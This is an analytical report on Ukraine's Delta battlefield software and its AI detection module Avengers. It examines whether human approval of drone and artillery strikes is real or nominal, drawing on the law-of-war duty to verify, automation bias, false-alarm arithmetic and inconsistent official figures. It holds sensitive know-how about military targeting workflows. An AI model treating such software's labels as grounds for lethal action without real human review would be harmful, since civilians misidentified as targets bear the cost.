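# Targeting software in the Russia–Ukraine war and its human checks

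## Delta, the steps of a strike, and what counts as a human check

Delta, the battle management system of Ukraine's armed forces, is a shared digital map of the front with linked tools for drone video, targets and drone missions. Soldiers open it on a laptop, tablet or phone. It collects drone footage, satellite images, radio intercepts and soldiers' reports, and its software scans the video and marks things that look like military objects. Commanders use Delta to find Russian troops and equipment and to send drones or artillery against them. It has more than 200,000 users, according to the BBC, as cited in TechRadar's *Better than Palantir*.

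An officer who once pieced a target together from radio calls and a paper map now often receives it on a screen, already labelled and with coordinates. The law of war requires the people who decide on an attack to verify that the target is military. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri based on interviews in Ukraine, concludes that human operators keep control over lethal decisions. That may well be right, but it leaves open how carefully they check each target, because a person's approval can follow ten minutes of watching a building or consist of a single tap on a marker.

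### From a volunteers' map to a system for all the forces

Delta grew out of the war in Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists took up arms in 2014. A volunteer group, Aerorozvidka, flew small reconnaissance drones there to help Ukrainian artillery aim. In *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report from Ukrainian command posts, Méheut and Konovalova (2026) quote the group's co-founder, Yaroslav Honchar, on the difficulty of getting what a drone saw to the guns. The information passed through a chain of radio calls, and by the time it arrived the target had often gone. The volunteers responded with a digital map on which users could pin a target for others to see. Accounts disagree about when this became Delta. CEPA, a Washington think tank, dates the early system to 2015, CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* to 2016, and Kostiuk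 and colleagues to 2017 (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services). The tool came out of several years of experiments, so there may be no correct date.

NATO paid for some of the early work through a trust fund. Honchar says the alliance hoped to draw Ukraine towards its doctrine of rapid coordination between forces. The Ukrainian army was less keen and for years kept to paper maps and radios. In January 2021 its leadership disbanded the experimental unit in which Delta's developers served, and a rival command system, Dzvin, competed for official support. Later that year the developers moved to a defence technology centre, which still runs Delta within the defence ministry.

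Delta had a problem with unverified entries before it used artificial intelligence. Personnel could enter Russian positions on the early map with too little verification, and according to TechRadar, wrong entries piled up until commanders could not tell whether the equipment on the map was real. The developers responded by adding other sources, including satellite intelligence and about 350 surveillance cameras.

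When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, Delta had about 50 registered users. Its team moved the data to servers abroad to keep it out of Russian hands. Working from a headquarters in nearly encircled Kyiv, Honchar used Delta to combine intelligence with tips from civilians who had watched tanks drive past their houses, and Ukrainian troops struck the more vulnerable parts of the Russian columns. This is Honchar's own account, and he has a stake in Delta's reputation, but Delta's growth to thousands of users within a month is not in doubt.

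Delta was in use before it had formal status. According to CSIS, the ministry took it over from the volunteers in 2023, and it was officially adopted in August 2024. On 6 August 2025 the defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, announced that he had signed an order to introduce Delta at all levels of the forces and make it the only channel for exchanging data. In *Ukraine's Delta system to become 'only source for data transfers' across AFU*, written for the defence publisher Janes, Rozouvan cautioned that nobody had said when the change would be complete.

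Several defence ministers have since spoken for Delta, so their dates in office matter when reading official claims. Shmyhal was still in office in October 2025. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister most closely associated with high-technology warfare, served from 14 January to 16 July 2026, according to the Polish news site Interia (*Zmiany w ukraińskim rządzie. Rada Najwyższa zdecydowała, jest nowy minister*). He was therefore minister when he spoke in May 2026, and articles from that September rightly call him a former minister. Parliament appointed Yevhenii Khmara on 19 August (Peleschuk and Dysa, 2026, *Zelensky faces fresh turmoil as Ukraine appoints new defence minister*). In November Khmara signed a letter of intent that would make Germany the first foreign country with access to Delta. The Germans would receive no Ukrainian combat data, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine (2026,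 *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA*). They would get the tools and have to decide for themselves how much checking to build around them.

### The parts of Delta, and Kropyva beside them

Four modules matter most for a strike. Vezha carries live drone video to command posts, where staff watch it, talk to the crews and place markers on the Delta map. Avengers, the AI platform, scans this video and marks probable military objects. Target Hub shows which friendly units can strike a reported target and passes the task to one of them. Mission Control records and manages drone missions, and in 2026 it replaced the paper forms that units used to report them.

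Most of these tools were designed to solve coordination problems. Mission Control began as a timetable that kept Ukrainian drones from jamming one another or flying overlapping missions. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's announcement *Kateryna Chernohorenko*, named after the deputy minister who presented Target Hub, lists the module's benefits as less duplication, clearer priorities, fewer errors and faster decisions. It doesn't list confirming that a target is lawful as a separate function. Units may well make that check on the video or by voice before anything reaches Target Hub, but a task's passage through the module doesn't prove that they did.

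Delta also holds material that a careful officer could use to check a target. CSIS reports that each object on the map has a classification, an image and source details, so users can contact the person who reported it. An officer showed Méheut and Konovalova the entry for a Russian howitzer, which listed the date it was first sighted, the number of attacks on it and the units that made them. But Delta never deletes data. If the first observer mislabels a vehicle, people who never saw the original footage can receive the wrong label with the marker.

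Volunteers wrote Kropyva, an application separate from Delta, in the mid-2010s to replace the paper maps and hand calculations of artillery crews. It became central to Ukrainian artillery fire control. It calculates firing solutions, tracks unit positions and takes in corrections from observers, and it runs on cheap devices without a connection. CSIS describes Kropyva and Delta as sharing data without full integration, and early in the full-scale war soldiers carried information between applications as screenshots. An artillery strike may thus begin as a marker in Delta and end as a calculation in Kropyva, with a radio call in between. Delta's records are the best single source on how Ukrainian forces handle targets, but they are incomplete.

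### The five steps of a strike

Soldiers call the whole run from finding a target to assessing the strike the kill chain. Armies divide it in different ways. NATO forces often use six stages (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess). For judging human checks, five steps serve better:

1. Detect. A person or a program notices something. An alert from software that no person has yet reviewed is a cue.
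2. Classify. Somebody works out what the object is and whether it is a lawful target. Once a person or a program puts it forward for attack, it is a nomination.
3. Approve and assign. An officer decides that the attack should go ahead and gives the task to a unit.
4. Attack. A crew fires or flies the weapon. A drone pilot with a working camera can still see the target at this point and break off.
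5. Confirm. Staff examine the result, usually on video, and log it.

In practice the steps overlap. Méheut and Konovalova describe a morning in the underground command post of Ukraine's First Separate Assault Regiment, where live drone footage showed coloured frames around objects. One frame flashed red around a Russian soldier sprinting along a tree line. A duty officer typed in the coordinates, a marker appeared on the map for all units in the area to see, and within minutes three attack drones were in the air. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and the video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.

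That scene shows detection, assignment, attack and confirmation, but not classification or approval. The reporters mention no separate decision between the red frame and the marker, or between the marker and the launch. The regiment's commander may have given standing permission for that stretch of ground, or someone may have nodded approval; we can't tell from the newspaper account. The software marked Russian equipment in green, Ukrainian forces in blue, and cases in which friend and foe were hard to tell apart in orange. Méheut and Konovalova mention no colour for a possible civilian.

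### The legal duty to verify

Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. It also requires them to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The duty therefore continues after approval and applies to a pilot who sees a child in the frame at the last moment. Proelium Law, a British law firm that has examined Ukraine's digital reporting of strikes, says the duty to verify is also part of customary law, citing Rule 16 of the International Committee of the Red Cross's study.

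Under Article 50, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for buildings that normally serve civilians, such as houses and schools. Article 41 prohibits attacks on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, so identifying someone as a Russian soldier is not always enough to classify them as a target.

There is no agreement on how much doubt is enough to stop an attack. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops. The meaning of "feasible" is also flexible. States generally read it as what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military needs. Article 57 does not set a minimum time for checking a target or require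 a second person to check it. A very short check of a tank firing from a field can be lawful, while a much longer check of a man in dark clothes on a village street can still be inadequate.

### Verified before, or confirmed after

Target verification, in the legal sense, means checking before an attack that the object is a lawful target. Official Ukrainian figures use "verified" for strike confirmation, which means checking afterwards whether the weapon hit. When Shmyhal announced the order of August 2025, the news agency UNN quoted him as citing more than half a million "verified destroyed and damaged targets" in a year. Two months later, Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian DELTA system has verified over 130,000 Russian targets hit* (2025) made this meaning clear by including "hit" in the headline. United24 Media shortened the same figure to 130,000 verified Russian targets. Readers who see that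 phrase without context will probably conclude that somebody checked 130,000 targets before the attack, but the figure counts hits confirmed afterwards.

*The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, uses the less misleading word "confirmed" for the drone strikes of June 2026. These counts feed a scheme that rewards units for strikes they can prove on video. The video can show that a drone hit a van, but a record of what anyone knew about the van when they chose it would also have to include the earlier footage and the messages that went with it.

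Proelium Law takes a more hopeful view of the same technology. The firm says drone video can help establish a target's status before an attack as well as record its destruction, and digital reporting leaves a trail that earlier wars rarely produced. Both points are fair, but they describe only what the tools permit. The firm also asks, but does not answer, whether internal incentives might push engagement numbers ahead of careful assessment.

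### Nominal review, automation bias and four questions

A review is nominal when the person who approves a target lacks the information, time or authority to reject a wrong one, even if that person is alert, well trained and sincere. Automation bias is a different problem, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Research on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s distinguished two forms, and both apply in a command post. A person may act on a wrong alert despite evidence against it, for instance by accepting a frame that labels a tractor as an armoured vehicle. A person may also miss something because no alert drew attention to it, such as a woman walking behind a truck that the software marked.

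Training and good interface design can reduce automation bias in an officer who has the means to disagree with the software, but they do little for one who sees only its label and has nothing to compare it with. Both problems get worse when officers are rushed.

Four questions, put to any check in the chain, help to tell real review from nominal review:

1. What does the person see beyond the software's output? A live feed, a second angle or a call to the observer all count. A still image with the software's frame already drawn on it adds little.
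2. How long do they have? The time has to suit the target and the number of other nominations in the queue.
3. Can they refuse? This covers formal authority and also what happens to an officer who uses it.
4. Are refusals recorded, with reasons?

The first three decide whether a check can stop a wrong strike. The fourth provides evidence, because an officer can refuse a target without writing it down, but then outsiders can't know how often that happens. The ministry's account of June 2026 counts drone strikes, new map objects, engagement reports and video streams, but gives no number for targets that officers turned down. Even with a good log, a unit that rejected none of a thousand nominations might have excellent observers or only a nominal review. The surest way to find out would be to put some known errors in the queue and see whether anyone caught them.

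Two invented cases show how to apply the questions. In the first, Avengers marks a van beside a farm some kilometres behind the Russian front. The duty officer, who has the live video, asks the drone crew to circle and sees soldiers unloading mortar rounds on the other side. She also calls the observer who reported the same van that morning and saw no civilians at the farm. This takes six minutes, and the van does not move. Her log for the day shows eleven nominations and two refusals, one of them because she could not tell whether two men by a well were soldiers. She approves the strike. The check passes on all four questions, and it would still pass if the van later turned out to belong to the farmer, because she had the means to check the target and used them.

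In the second case, another officer sees the same van as a marker labeled "military vehicle" with a cropped still. Fourteen more markers are waiting, and a pilot is already in the air with a few minutes of battery left. The officer has no live feed. He can ignore a marker but has no way to reject it, and his commander has been asking why so many targets are not being struck. He approves after nine seconds. A human has approved the strike and his name is in the record, but the review is nominal, even if the van was full of mortar rounds. The video of the burning van would look the same in both cases, and both strikes would enter the statistics as confirmed.

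## Confirming what the software detects

Both invented officers worked from a marker that somebody else had put on the map. If that person had mislabelled the van, even the careful officer would have started from a false belief. The first human check in many strikes therefore comes earlier, when someone reviews what the software has found in a video and decides whether to publish it.

James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor, describes this step more fully than the Ukrainian defence ministry does. He spent six months with Security Assistance Group–Ukraine, the US command that coordinates military aid, and wrote about Delta for the Modern War Institute at West Point in August 2026. He wants the US Army to license Delta, and he writes far more about speed than about mistakes. But he saw parts of the system in use, and his account of the steps agrees with the ministry's description of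 what the modules do.

### From a video feed to the map

Andreasen's example starts with an operator who has thirty live feeds open in Vezha, chosen by unit and location from the many more available. They include feeds from crews supporting the current operation and from neighbouring crews whose drones cover some of the same ground. The practical case for Avengers is that nobody can watch thirty videos properly. An operator who divided their attention equally would look at each for two seconds a minute.

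When Avengers finds a probable vehicle in video from another crew's drone, an alert flashes beside that feed. The alert is only a cue for the operator, who looks at the video, decides what the object is and publishes it to a Delta layer, a set of map objects that users can filter and share. The record includes coordinates, a time, an image, the source and the handle of the person who reported it. Users in the area with access to the layer see the object immediately, and Delta can send them an alert.

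According to Andreasen, the operator classifies the object "only to the level the evidence supports". The label can be as specific as "howitzer" or as vague as "car", and the operator can mark the object as friendly, enemy or unknown. This is the most valuable part of the procedure for avoiding wrong targets, because an operator with a blurry picture can put something on the map without claiming that it is a Russian weapon. It only helps if later users keep that uncertainty in mind. A "car" of unknown affiliation on a road behind the Russian front may be carrying an officer or a family leaving the village, and someone who assumes that all traffic there is military will treat both as military.

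The duty officer whom Méheut and Konovalova watched logging the running soldier's coordinates may not have needed to choose a label. People in the room could see the man on live video, and a soldier in the open is easier to identify than a vehicle parked under trees. Still, the software had already sorted him by colour before anyone typed. The orange frames at least show an officer where the software's classification is uncertain, but the reporters don't describe what happens next, for instance whether someone must call the drone crew. They do report that the bunker had dozens of screens and that one duty officer wore three headsets at once.

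### Targets that a person finds first

People spot many targets by watching video, without any cue from software. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Independent assessment confirms DELTA remains compliant with all cybersecurity standards after scaling*, defines Avengers as a platform for detecting enemy vehicles and equipment. Its examples are tanks, armoured vehicles and light vehicles, not soldiers on foot. Yet people are a large share of what drones attack. Of the 820,000 engagement reports that the ministry counted in Delta over a year, almost 240,000, or 29 percent, concerned enemy personnel.

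The red frame around the running soldier shows that some software in command posts now detects people, although Méheut and Konovalova don't name the program that drew it. In August 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, listed infantry among the objects in its training data, alongside tanks, artillery, air defence and drones. The list doesn't include dugouts or buildings, although the ministry counts strikes on shelters. Presumably people still find most of those by watching feeds, reading radio intercepts or taking calls from observers. So people probably make the whole judgment about a house, which the law presumes is in civilian use when there is doubt.

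Avengers also can't mark anything in video it doesn't process, and the ministry's figures for how much it processes are hard to reconcile. The ministry says that Delta carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, or over two million a month, and that the detection system processes more than 100,000 a month. If both figures count streams the same way, the AI processes about one in twenty. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* (2026) repeats a third ministry figure, more than 50,000 streams a month from unmanned systems along the front. The ministry may count a new stream each time a connection drops in one total and whole flights in another. Without an explanation of the difference, these figures don't show that Avengers scans everything that passes through Vezha.

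Detection at night was another gap. In October 2025 the defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, said that work on it was still under way, according to Euromaidan Press's *Data-driven warfare* (2025). By August 2026 the ministry claimed that detection worked by day and night.

The Delta map gives a rough idea of how much people still contribute. Troops add more than 8 million new objects to it every month. In September 2024, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* that Avengers was detecting 12,000 pieces of equipment a week, or about 52,000 a month. Even if that had grown tenfold by 2026 and operators had published every detection, Avengers would account for 6 or 7 percent of the new objects. The comparison is crude, since map objects include things like obstacles and friendly drone activity, but it suggests that most entries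 come from somewhere other than Avengers.

Three objects a second is about forty a month for each of Delta's 200,000 users. Many users probably publish nothing, so the busiest observers must handle many more, but the total doesn't prove that people approve objects without properly checking them.

### Joining sightings into one record

Andreasen values the record behind each marker more than the marker. The record can hold earlier observations, the object's current status and the evidence for its classification. When another reconnaissance crew finds the same gun somewhere else, it can add its report to the existing record. An electronic warfare team may recognise a transmitter that a video analyst could not. Intelligence staff go through the layers and correct or refine entries. Adding to a shared file in this way is the simplest form of data fusion.

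The howitzer entry that an officer opened for Méheut and Konovalova lists earlier attacks, which should stop the next unit from using a drone on a gun that is already wrecked or repeating a method that has failed. The reporters note that US units arriving in Afghanistan often repeated their predecessors' mistakes because nobody had passed the information on. The entry's history also helps officers verify a target, since several weeks of sightings by different crews are better grounds for calling something a howitzer than a single frame.

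Fusion can also mean that software connects the sightings. The First Separate Assault Regiment used Delta to process scattered reports of Russian soldiers and equipment that often meant nothing on their own. In one instance, Méheut and Konovalova write, the software combined the reports and revealed a hidden Russian artillery crew. They don't say whether Delta proposed the location or an officer noticed the pattern once all the reports were on one map.

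A target fused from several sources is harder to check than one that comes from a single video. A reviewer can watch the video, but a fused target may have no picture in which the gun is visible. For example, the software might link a truck that enters a wood at dusk, a radio signal from the same wood and a muzzle flash two hundred metres away. All three reports can be accurate even if the conclusion that they belong to one gun crew is wrong. The reviewer has to judge whether they are connected, which takes more time and more knowledge of the area than looking at a video frame.

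Connecting sightings of the same vehicle is difficult even within a single clip. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (Kostiv, Adamovskyi and colleagues, 2025) describes software that tries to recognise that a truck in one frame is the same truck in the next. Two of the researchers belong to the ministry centre that builds Avengers. Analysing every frame takes too much computing, so such systems look at around five frames a second out of thirty or more. Between those frames the truck and the drone both move, and compression for streaming blurs the picture. In the best of three training runs, the software still confused the identity of vehicles 471 times. Matching is harder when two crews film the same truck an hour apart, because there is no continuous video between the sightings.

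Failures of this kind can make weak evidence look strong. Three reports of a gun may all rest on one sighting if two of the crews were watching the same feed and the third reported the gun because it was already on the map. A user can check for this in the source field of a Delta record, provided that the earlier reporters filled it in properly.

### How mistakes stay in the record

Andreasen advises the US Army to have units practise dealing with failures such as stale tracks, duplicate reports, conflicting classifications, camouflage and decoys. He doesn't present these as failures he saw in Ukraine, though one would expect them in a map that thousands of people edit.

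A position goes stale when a vehicle drives off and its marker stays. A drone crew that flies to the old coordinates may find a different vehicle there and mistake it for the recorded one. The timestamp can prevent this if someone notices, for example, that a noon mission relies on a sighting from dawn. Duplicates are harder to spot. If one truck has two markers and a crew destroys it, the second marker may still show a live target, and another crew may send a drone to the wreck, where by then there may be wounded men.

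Decoys such as plywood howitzers are built to look real on camera, so the image alone can't confirm a target. The attack history may reveal a decoy, because a gun that has taken six hits without burning or moving is probably fake. Striking a decoy wastes a drone but usually harms nobody. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study that draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, reports that recognition software detects decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but that the models need constant updates from the field as the enemy adapts.

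A wrong label is more dangerous and more likely to last. The first observer has the moving video, knows the angle and remembers how unsure they were, but the next user may have only the label and a still image. If the image is poor, that user can't reassess the object properly and may accept the label and add a new sighting under it, so that two people appear to have confirmed it. An analyst can correct the entry, and anyone can message the original reporter, though that person may be asleep or have rotated out. Neither Andreasen nor the Times reporters describe a strike that went wrong because of a bad record, but this is only weak evidence that none did, since both relied on what the Ukrainian military let them see.

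Software may soon add another step between an officer and the original evidence. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, showed Méheut and Konovalova SPECTR, a chatbot-like assistant that links to Delta and other military software and answers questions. Commanders will soon be able to test it when planning attacks. The ministry has also opened a separate assistant to every Delta user. *AI assistant for DELTA is now available to all users*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes that assistant as a guide to the system's functions, such as building a route.

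If SPECTR draws on target records, its answer to a commander who asks where the guns are will depend on the labels in those records, including the wrong ones. The commander could still check the answer if each item in it led back to an image, a time and a reporter. Nobody has said publicly whether SPECTR's answers will do this. Tsvok told LB.ua, in *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026), that systems should be able to justify and explain their outputs, but he was talking about automating officers' paperwork.

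### What the 70 percent figure measures

Descriptions of Avengers nearly always include two numbers, which Ukraine's Ministry of Defence published in *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds* in 2025, after a conference in London. According to the ministry, the platform can identify 70 percent of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams and can detect a single item in 2.2 seconds. Read literally, the first number is a detection rate, meaning that Avengers marks about 70 of every 100 Russian vehicles visible in the video and misses the rest. The second is the software's speed and doesn't include the time a person takes to look at the result.

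The wording has changed since. In October 2025 Shmyhal spoke of 70 percent accuracy in detecting unique pieces of equipment, according to Euromaidan Press. Accuracy normally means the share of all judgments that are right, but a listener could easily take it to mean that seven alerts in ten are correct. According to the government site Digital State, Avengers recognises and classifies 70 percent of equipment, which would mean it also gets the type right. By August 2026 the ministry was claiming 70 percent of all enemy targets. It would be odd for the same number to be true of such different claims while the developers were retraining the model and adding night detection. Press officers may have reused a familiar figure.

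None of these statements comes with a test method. It would matter whether the footage came from summer or winter, how high the drones flew, and whether a vehicle that the software marks once in a minute of video counts as found. The ministry announced that outside experts had examined Delta, including Vezha and Avengers, over two months and found no deviations from more than 160 requirements, but those requirements concerned information security, not detection accuracy. Other governments now have reasons to ask about accuracy too. Britain signed an agreement with Ukraine on 24 August 2026 that gives it access to the Avengers training data. It is considering that data for "decision support and target identification functions", a defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*.

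The ministry said in 2024 that Avengers lowers the risk of errors caused by fatigue, which is plausible. Kostiv and colleagues call such software a copilot for the intelligence officer, because people who monitor several streams at once miss things. But Avengers gives no alert for the 30% of vehicles it misses, and an operator who has learned to look where the alerts are will probably miss them too.

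### How many alerts are wrong

To judge how far to trust an alert, an operator needs to know the software's detection rate, how often it raises an alert when there is no vehicle, and how common vehicles are in the video. The ministry publishes no false-alarm rate alongside its 70 percent detection rate.

Even if Avengers performs equally well in every sector, the share of its alerts that are correct depends on how often vehicles appear in the footage. Suppose that it raises an alert in 5 percent of the video clips that contain no vehicle. This is a round number for illustration, and the real rate could be much higher or lower. If a unit receives 1,000 clips and 100 show a vehicle, the software finds 70 of those and raises 45 false alerts in the other 900, so 61 percent of its 115 alerts are correct. In a quiet sector where only 10 clips in 1,000 show a vehicle, it finds 7 and raises about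 50 false alerts, so only about one alert in eight is correct.

| Clips with a vehicle, out of 1,000 | Assumed false-alarm rate | Right cues | Wrong cues | Share of cues that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 70 | 45 | 61% |
| 10 | 5% | 7 | about 50 | 12% |
| 100 | 1% | 70 | 9 | 89% |
| 10 | 1% | 7 | about 10 | 41% |

Even at 1 percent, most of the cues in the quiet sector are wrong. An operator who learned the job on a busy stretch of front, where alerts usually turned out to be vehicles, would trust them too readily in a quiet one. Quiet sectors include roads and villages further back, where civilians are more likely to be living. Operators can also trust alerts too little, and some soldiers distrust automatic recognition altogether. The table counts a cue as "right" if a vehicle was there, even if it was a farmer's.

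One way developers can reduce false alarms is to track an object over several frames, and Kostiv and colleagues give this as a reason for tracking. A patch of shadow that looks like a truck in one frame often stops looking like one as the drone moves. They collected 119 public videos for testing, looking mainly for ones that showed two or more vehicles, and their three categories (heavy armour, light military vehicles and trucks) are all military. This footage suits a study of tracking, but it can't supply the missing false-alarm rate. Measuring how often software flags an empty field or a civilian van would require testing it on hours of footage in which nothing happens and on roads with ordinary traffic.

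### Learning from the war's own footage

The false-alarm rate also depends on the models' training data. The ministry's training set contains 5 million annotated frames, most from Delta, and it grows continuously. In March 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said the frames came from tens of thousands of combat flights and that networks trained on them already detected ground and air targets in Delta, RBC-Ukraine reported. Ukrainian companies can now train their own models on the same data.

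According to Digital State, people labelled the data by hand. Kostiv and colleagues found that hand labelling worked better than letting a general-purpose image model draw the outlines for their training data. The model often outlined background texture as objects and missed small, blurry vehicles. With hand-drawn boxes, the tracker confused the identity of vehicles 471 times, compared with 572 with the automatic labels, though its overall scores improved only slightly.

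Retraining has to continue because the Russians change their camouflage. The ministry says that it adds new data with practical value in combat, but it doesn't say how much of that is footage of confirmed strikes, or whether cues that operators rejected go back to the developers. Confirmed footage is attractive because somebody has already looked at it twice, but it shows only the vehicles that people or software found. Labellers never see the ones that everybody missed, so the model would get better at what it can already do. And if a crew destroyed a tractor that the record called an armoured vehicle, the video would confirm the hit and could bring the wrong label into the training set. Rejected cues would be the best material for teaching a model to raise fewer false alarms. It is not public whether Ukrainian developers already deal with these problems.

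In June 2026 Tsvok told LB.ua that his centre was still working out with military units how to measure what AI contributes. He mentioned a faster kill chain and more accurate strikes as gains. He also said that machines, like people, can make mistakes, so his centre follows a model in which AI recommends and a human decides.

### Four questions for the operator's check

In Andreasen's account, the operator sees much more than the software's output. Vezha shows the live video, and the operator can ask the drone crew questions or request another look from a different side. Someone who later sees the same object as a marker may have only the still image and the label, unless they open the record and ask.

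No published source gives the time operators spend on a cue. The pressure should be lower than at the moment of launch, because publishing an object doesn't yet send a drone to it. But twenty-nine other feeds are running while the operator studies one, and a moving vehicle will soon be out of view.

Operators seem able to reject an alert easily, since they can ignore it or publish the object as "unknown", and Andreasen mentions no penalty for either. But rewards of money and equipment may encourage them to confirm it. Shmyhal said in October 2025 that soldiers could now use Delta to report targets detected more than 20 kilometres from the line of contact, and that reconnaissance units would get additional incentives, according to Euromaidan Press. He mentioned no reward for dismissing a false alert. Video of areas that far from the line probably shows fewer vehicles than video of the front,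 as in the quiet sector of the example, so a larger share of the alerts would be wrong.

A published object carries the name of whoever reported it, but neither Andreasen nor the ministry mentions a log of the alerts that operators dismiss. If Delta keeps one, the ministry could count alerts and dismissals in each sector and publish how many of the software's alerts operators reject.

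## Approving a target and assigning a weapon

After an operator publishes an object to the Delta map, someone has to decide whether to attack it and with what weapon. Ukrainian forces often leave that decision to the commander on the spot, who may approve the target and choose the drone crew in a single step.

### Who may order a strike

According to Andreasen's article for the Modern War Institute, the commander who "owns the area", meaning the one whose unit is responsible for that ground, can attack a valid target with any available weapon without sending each case to a distant headquarters. Higher commanders set priorities, boundaries between units and restrictions on fire, and decide who may engage. They can also follow events on the shared map and redirect the effort.

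This is delegated engagement authority, under which a more junior officer must decide on each target. It differs from standing permission to shoot at anything in an area, which is given once and covers everything that turns up later. The launch against the running soldier would fit either arrangement.

Andreasen writes that Ukrainian practice delegates authority to the lowest level able to act, but he doesn't specify a rank. The person with authority could be a battalion commander, a company commander or a duty officer acting in a commander's name. The duty to verify applies to whoever plans or decides on the attack, so a captain who does either has the same obligation as a general.

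Delegating approval to local commanders can improve accuracy as well as speed. A local commander knows which villages still have residents and where his own patrols are, and he can message the observer. But a distant headquarters may know things he doesn't, such as the position of a special forces team or the route of an evacuation convoy. It also has less at stake than an officer whose own men are under fire.

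### From a written report to Target Hub

Under the older procedure, a unit that found a target sent a report up the command chain and waited for a decision. Ukraine's 8th Corps claims this sometimes took up to three days, long enough for the target to move, according to Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes*.

With Target Hub, a scout or drone operator enters the target in Delta, and the software lists the units available to hit it. A commander then sends the task to one of them. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says Target Hub also shows which targets other units are already handling, and RFE/RL (2026) describes the module as a way to avoid needless repeat strikes.

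In early 2026 the 8th Corps announced the results of a trial in which its Kursk Grouping, in partnership with the defence ministry, had used Target Hub for two months of combat in the north-east. The corps presented itself as the pioneer, but the module was older. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI war room just got real* (2025) had described it as part of Delta the previous August, and the ministry had earlier thanked three other formations for advising on its design. The corps may have been the first to run a whole grouping's strikes through Target Hub.

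The corps said that the procedure now takes minutes. It did not give the number of targets, the average time or the number of strikes on wrong targets. "Up to three days" is the slowest case under the old procedure, while "minutes" is apparently the usual case under the new one, so comparing them overstates the typical gain. Euromaidan Press qualified its account with the condition that the module works as well as the corps claims.

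The corps compared Target Hub to an online taxi service that sends the nearest free car to a client. Target Hub does a similar kind of matching, and it can match a unit to a target very well even when the target's identity is in doubt. A taxi company doesn't have this problem because the client has ordered the car. With Target Hub, someone has to establish the target's identity before the matching starts, or the commander has to do it when he taps on a unit.

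Hryfon Zakhid, a Ukrainian mobile app, now does similar work. It lets one person with a tablet send crews their targets as they come up, without a radio call, according to *Ukraine's new Hryfon Zakhid runs the whole drone chain on one screen* (Mukhina, 2026). Radio was slow and could be jammed, but a voice call gave the crew a natural moment to ask what the target was. If the app or a chat channel makes it easy, a crew with a tablet can still ask.

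### What the published times measure

In an interview that The Lowdown Blog (2025) reposted in November, Yurii Myronenko, deputy defence minister for innovation and a former drone commander, told Business Insider that before Delta, as much as 72 hours could pass between detecting a Russian target and relaying the data for a strike. Briefly's *Ukraine's digital war tool cut the time between finding and striking Russian*, a summary of the interview, gives the current cycle as around two minutes. If both figures cover the same steps, the two minutes end when the data is relayed and don't include the weapon's flight.

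Myronenko's figures are hard to reconcile with those of the 8th Corps. He said the 72-hour delay was from before Delta, but a few months later the corps described waits of up to three days, although Delta was by then in wide use. Both could be right if the data travelled in two minutes and the decision took three days. In that case, Delta had already solved the problem of passing on information, and Target Hub removed the wait for approval. Alternatively, the two officials may have been repeating the same round number.

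A battalion chief of staff in the Khartiia Corps, part of Ukraine's National Guard, gave Méheut and Konovalova more modest figures. He said the time between a unit reporting an enemy position and the first artillery rounds being fired had fallen from at least 20 minutes to three to five. These figures exclude any time a drone crew spent watching the position before the report, as well as the shell's flight time.

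The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* took its figure from the Times but changed its meaning by applying it to drones. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs six minutes just to reach a target ten kilometres away.

Méheut and Konovalova also write that anything moving in the "kill zone", the miles-wide strip along the front that drones watch constantly, can be spotted and hit "within seconds". The article cites no measurement for this, and its own example, the pursuit of the running soldier, took minutes. An armed drone already overhead could hit a target within seconds, but an officer would then have hardly any time to approve it. Either the pilot would decide, or an earlier order would already cover the whole strip.

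*Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*, from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that some Russian artillery targeting cycles take three minutes and others 30. RUSI regards three minutes as close to the physical limit, since a shell needs 75 seconds to reach a target 25 kilometres away. If the three minutes include the shell's flight, 105 seconds remain for reporting, deciding, calculating, aiming and loading.

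| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myronenko, in Briefly | Detection | Strike data relayed | Up to 72 hours | About 2 minutes |
| 8th Corps, in Euromaidan Press | Written report | Decision | Up to 3 days | "Minutes" |
| Khartiia officer, in Méheut and Konovalova | Report of a position | First artillery rounds fired | At least 20 minutes | 3–5 minutes |
| Reporters' description, in Méheut and Konovalova | Movement spotted | Hit | Not given | "Within seconds" |
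| Russian artillery, in RUSI | Not given | Not given | Not given | 3 or 30 minutes |

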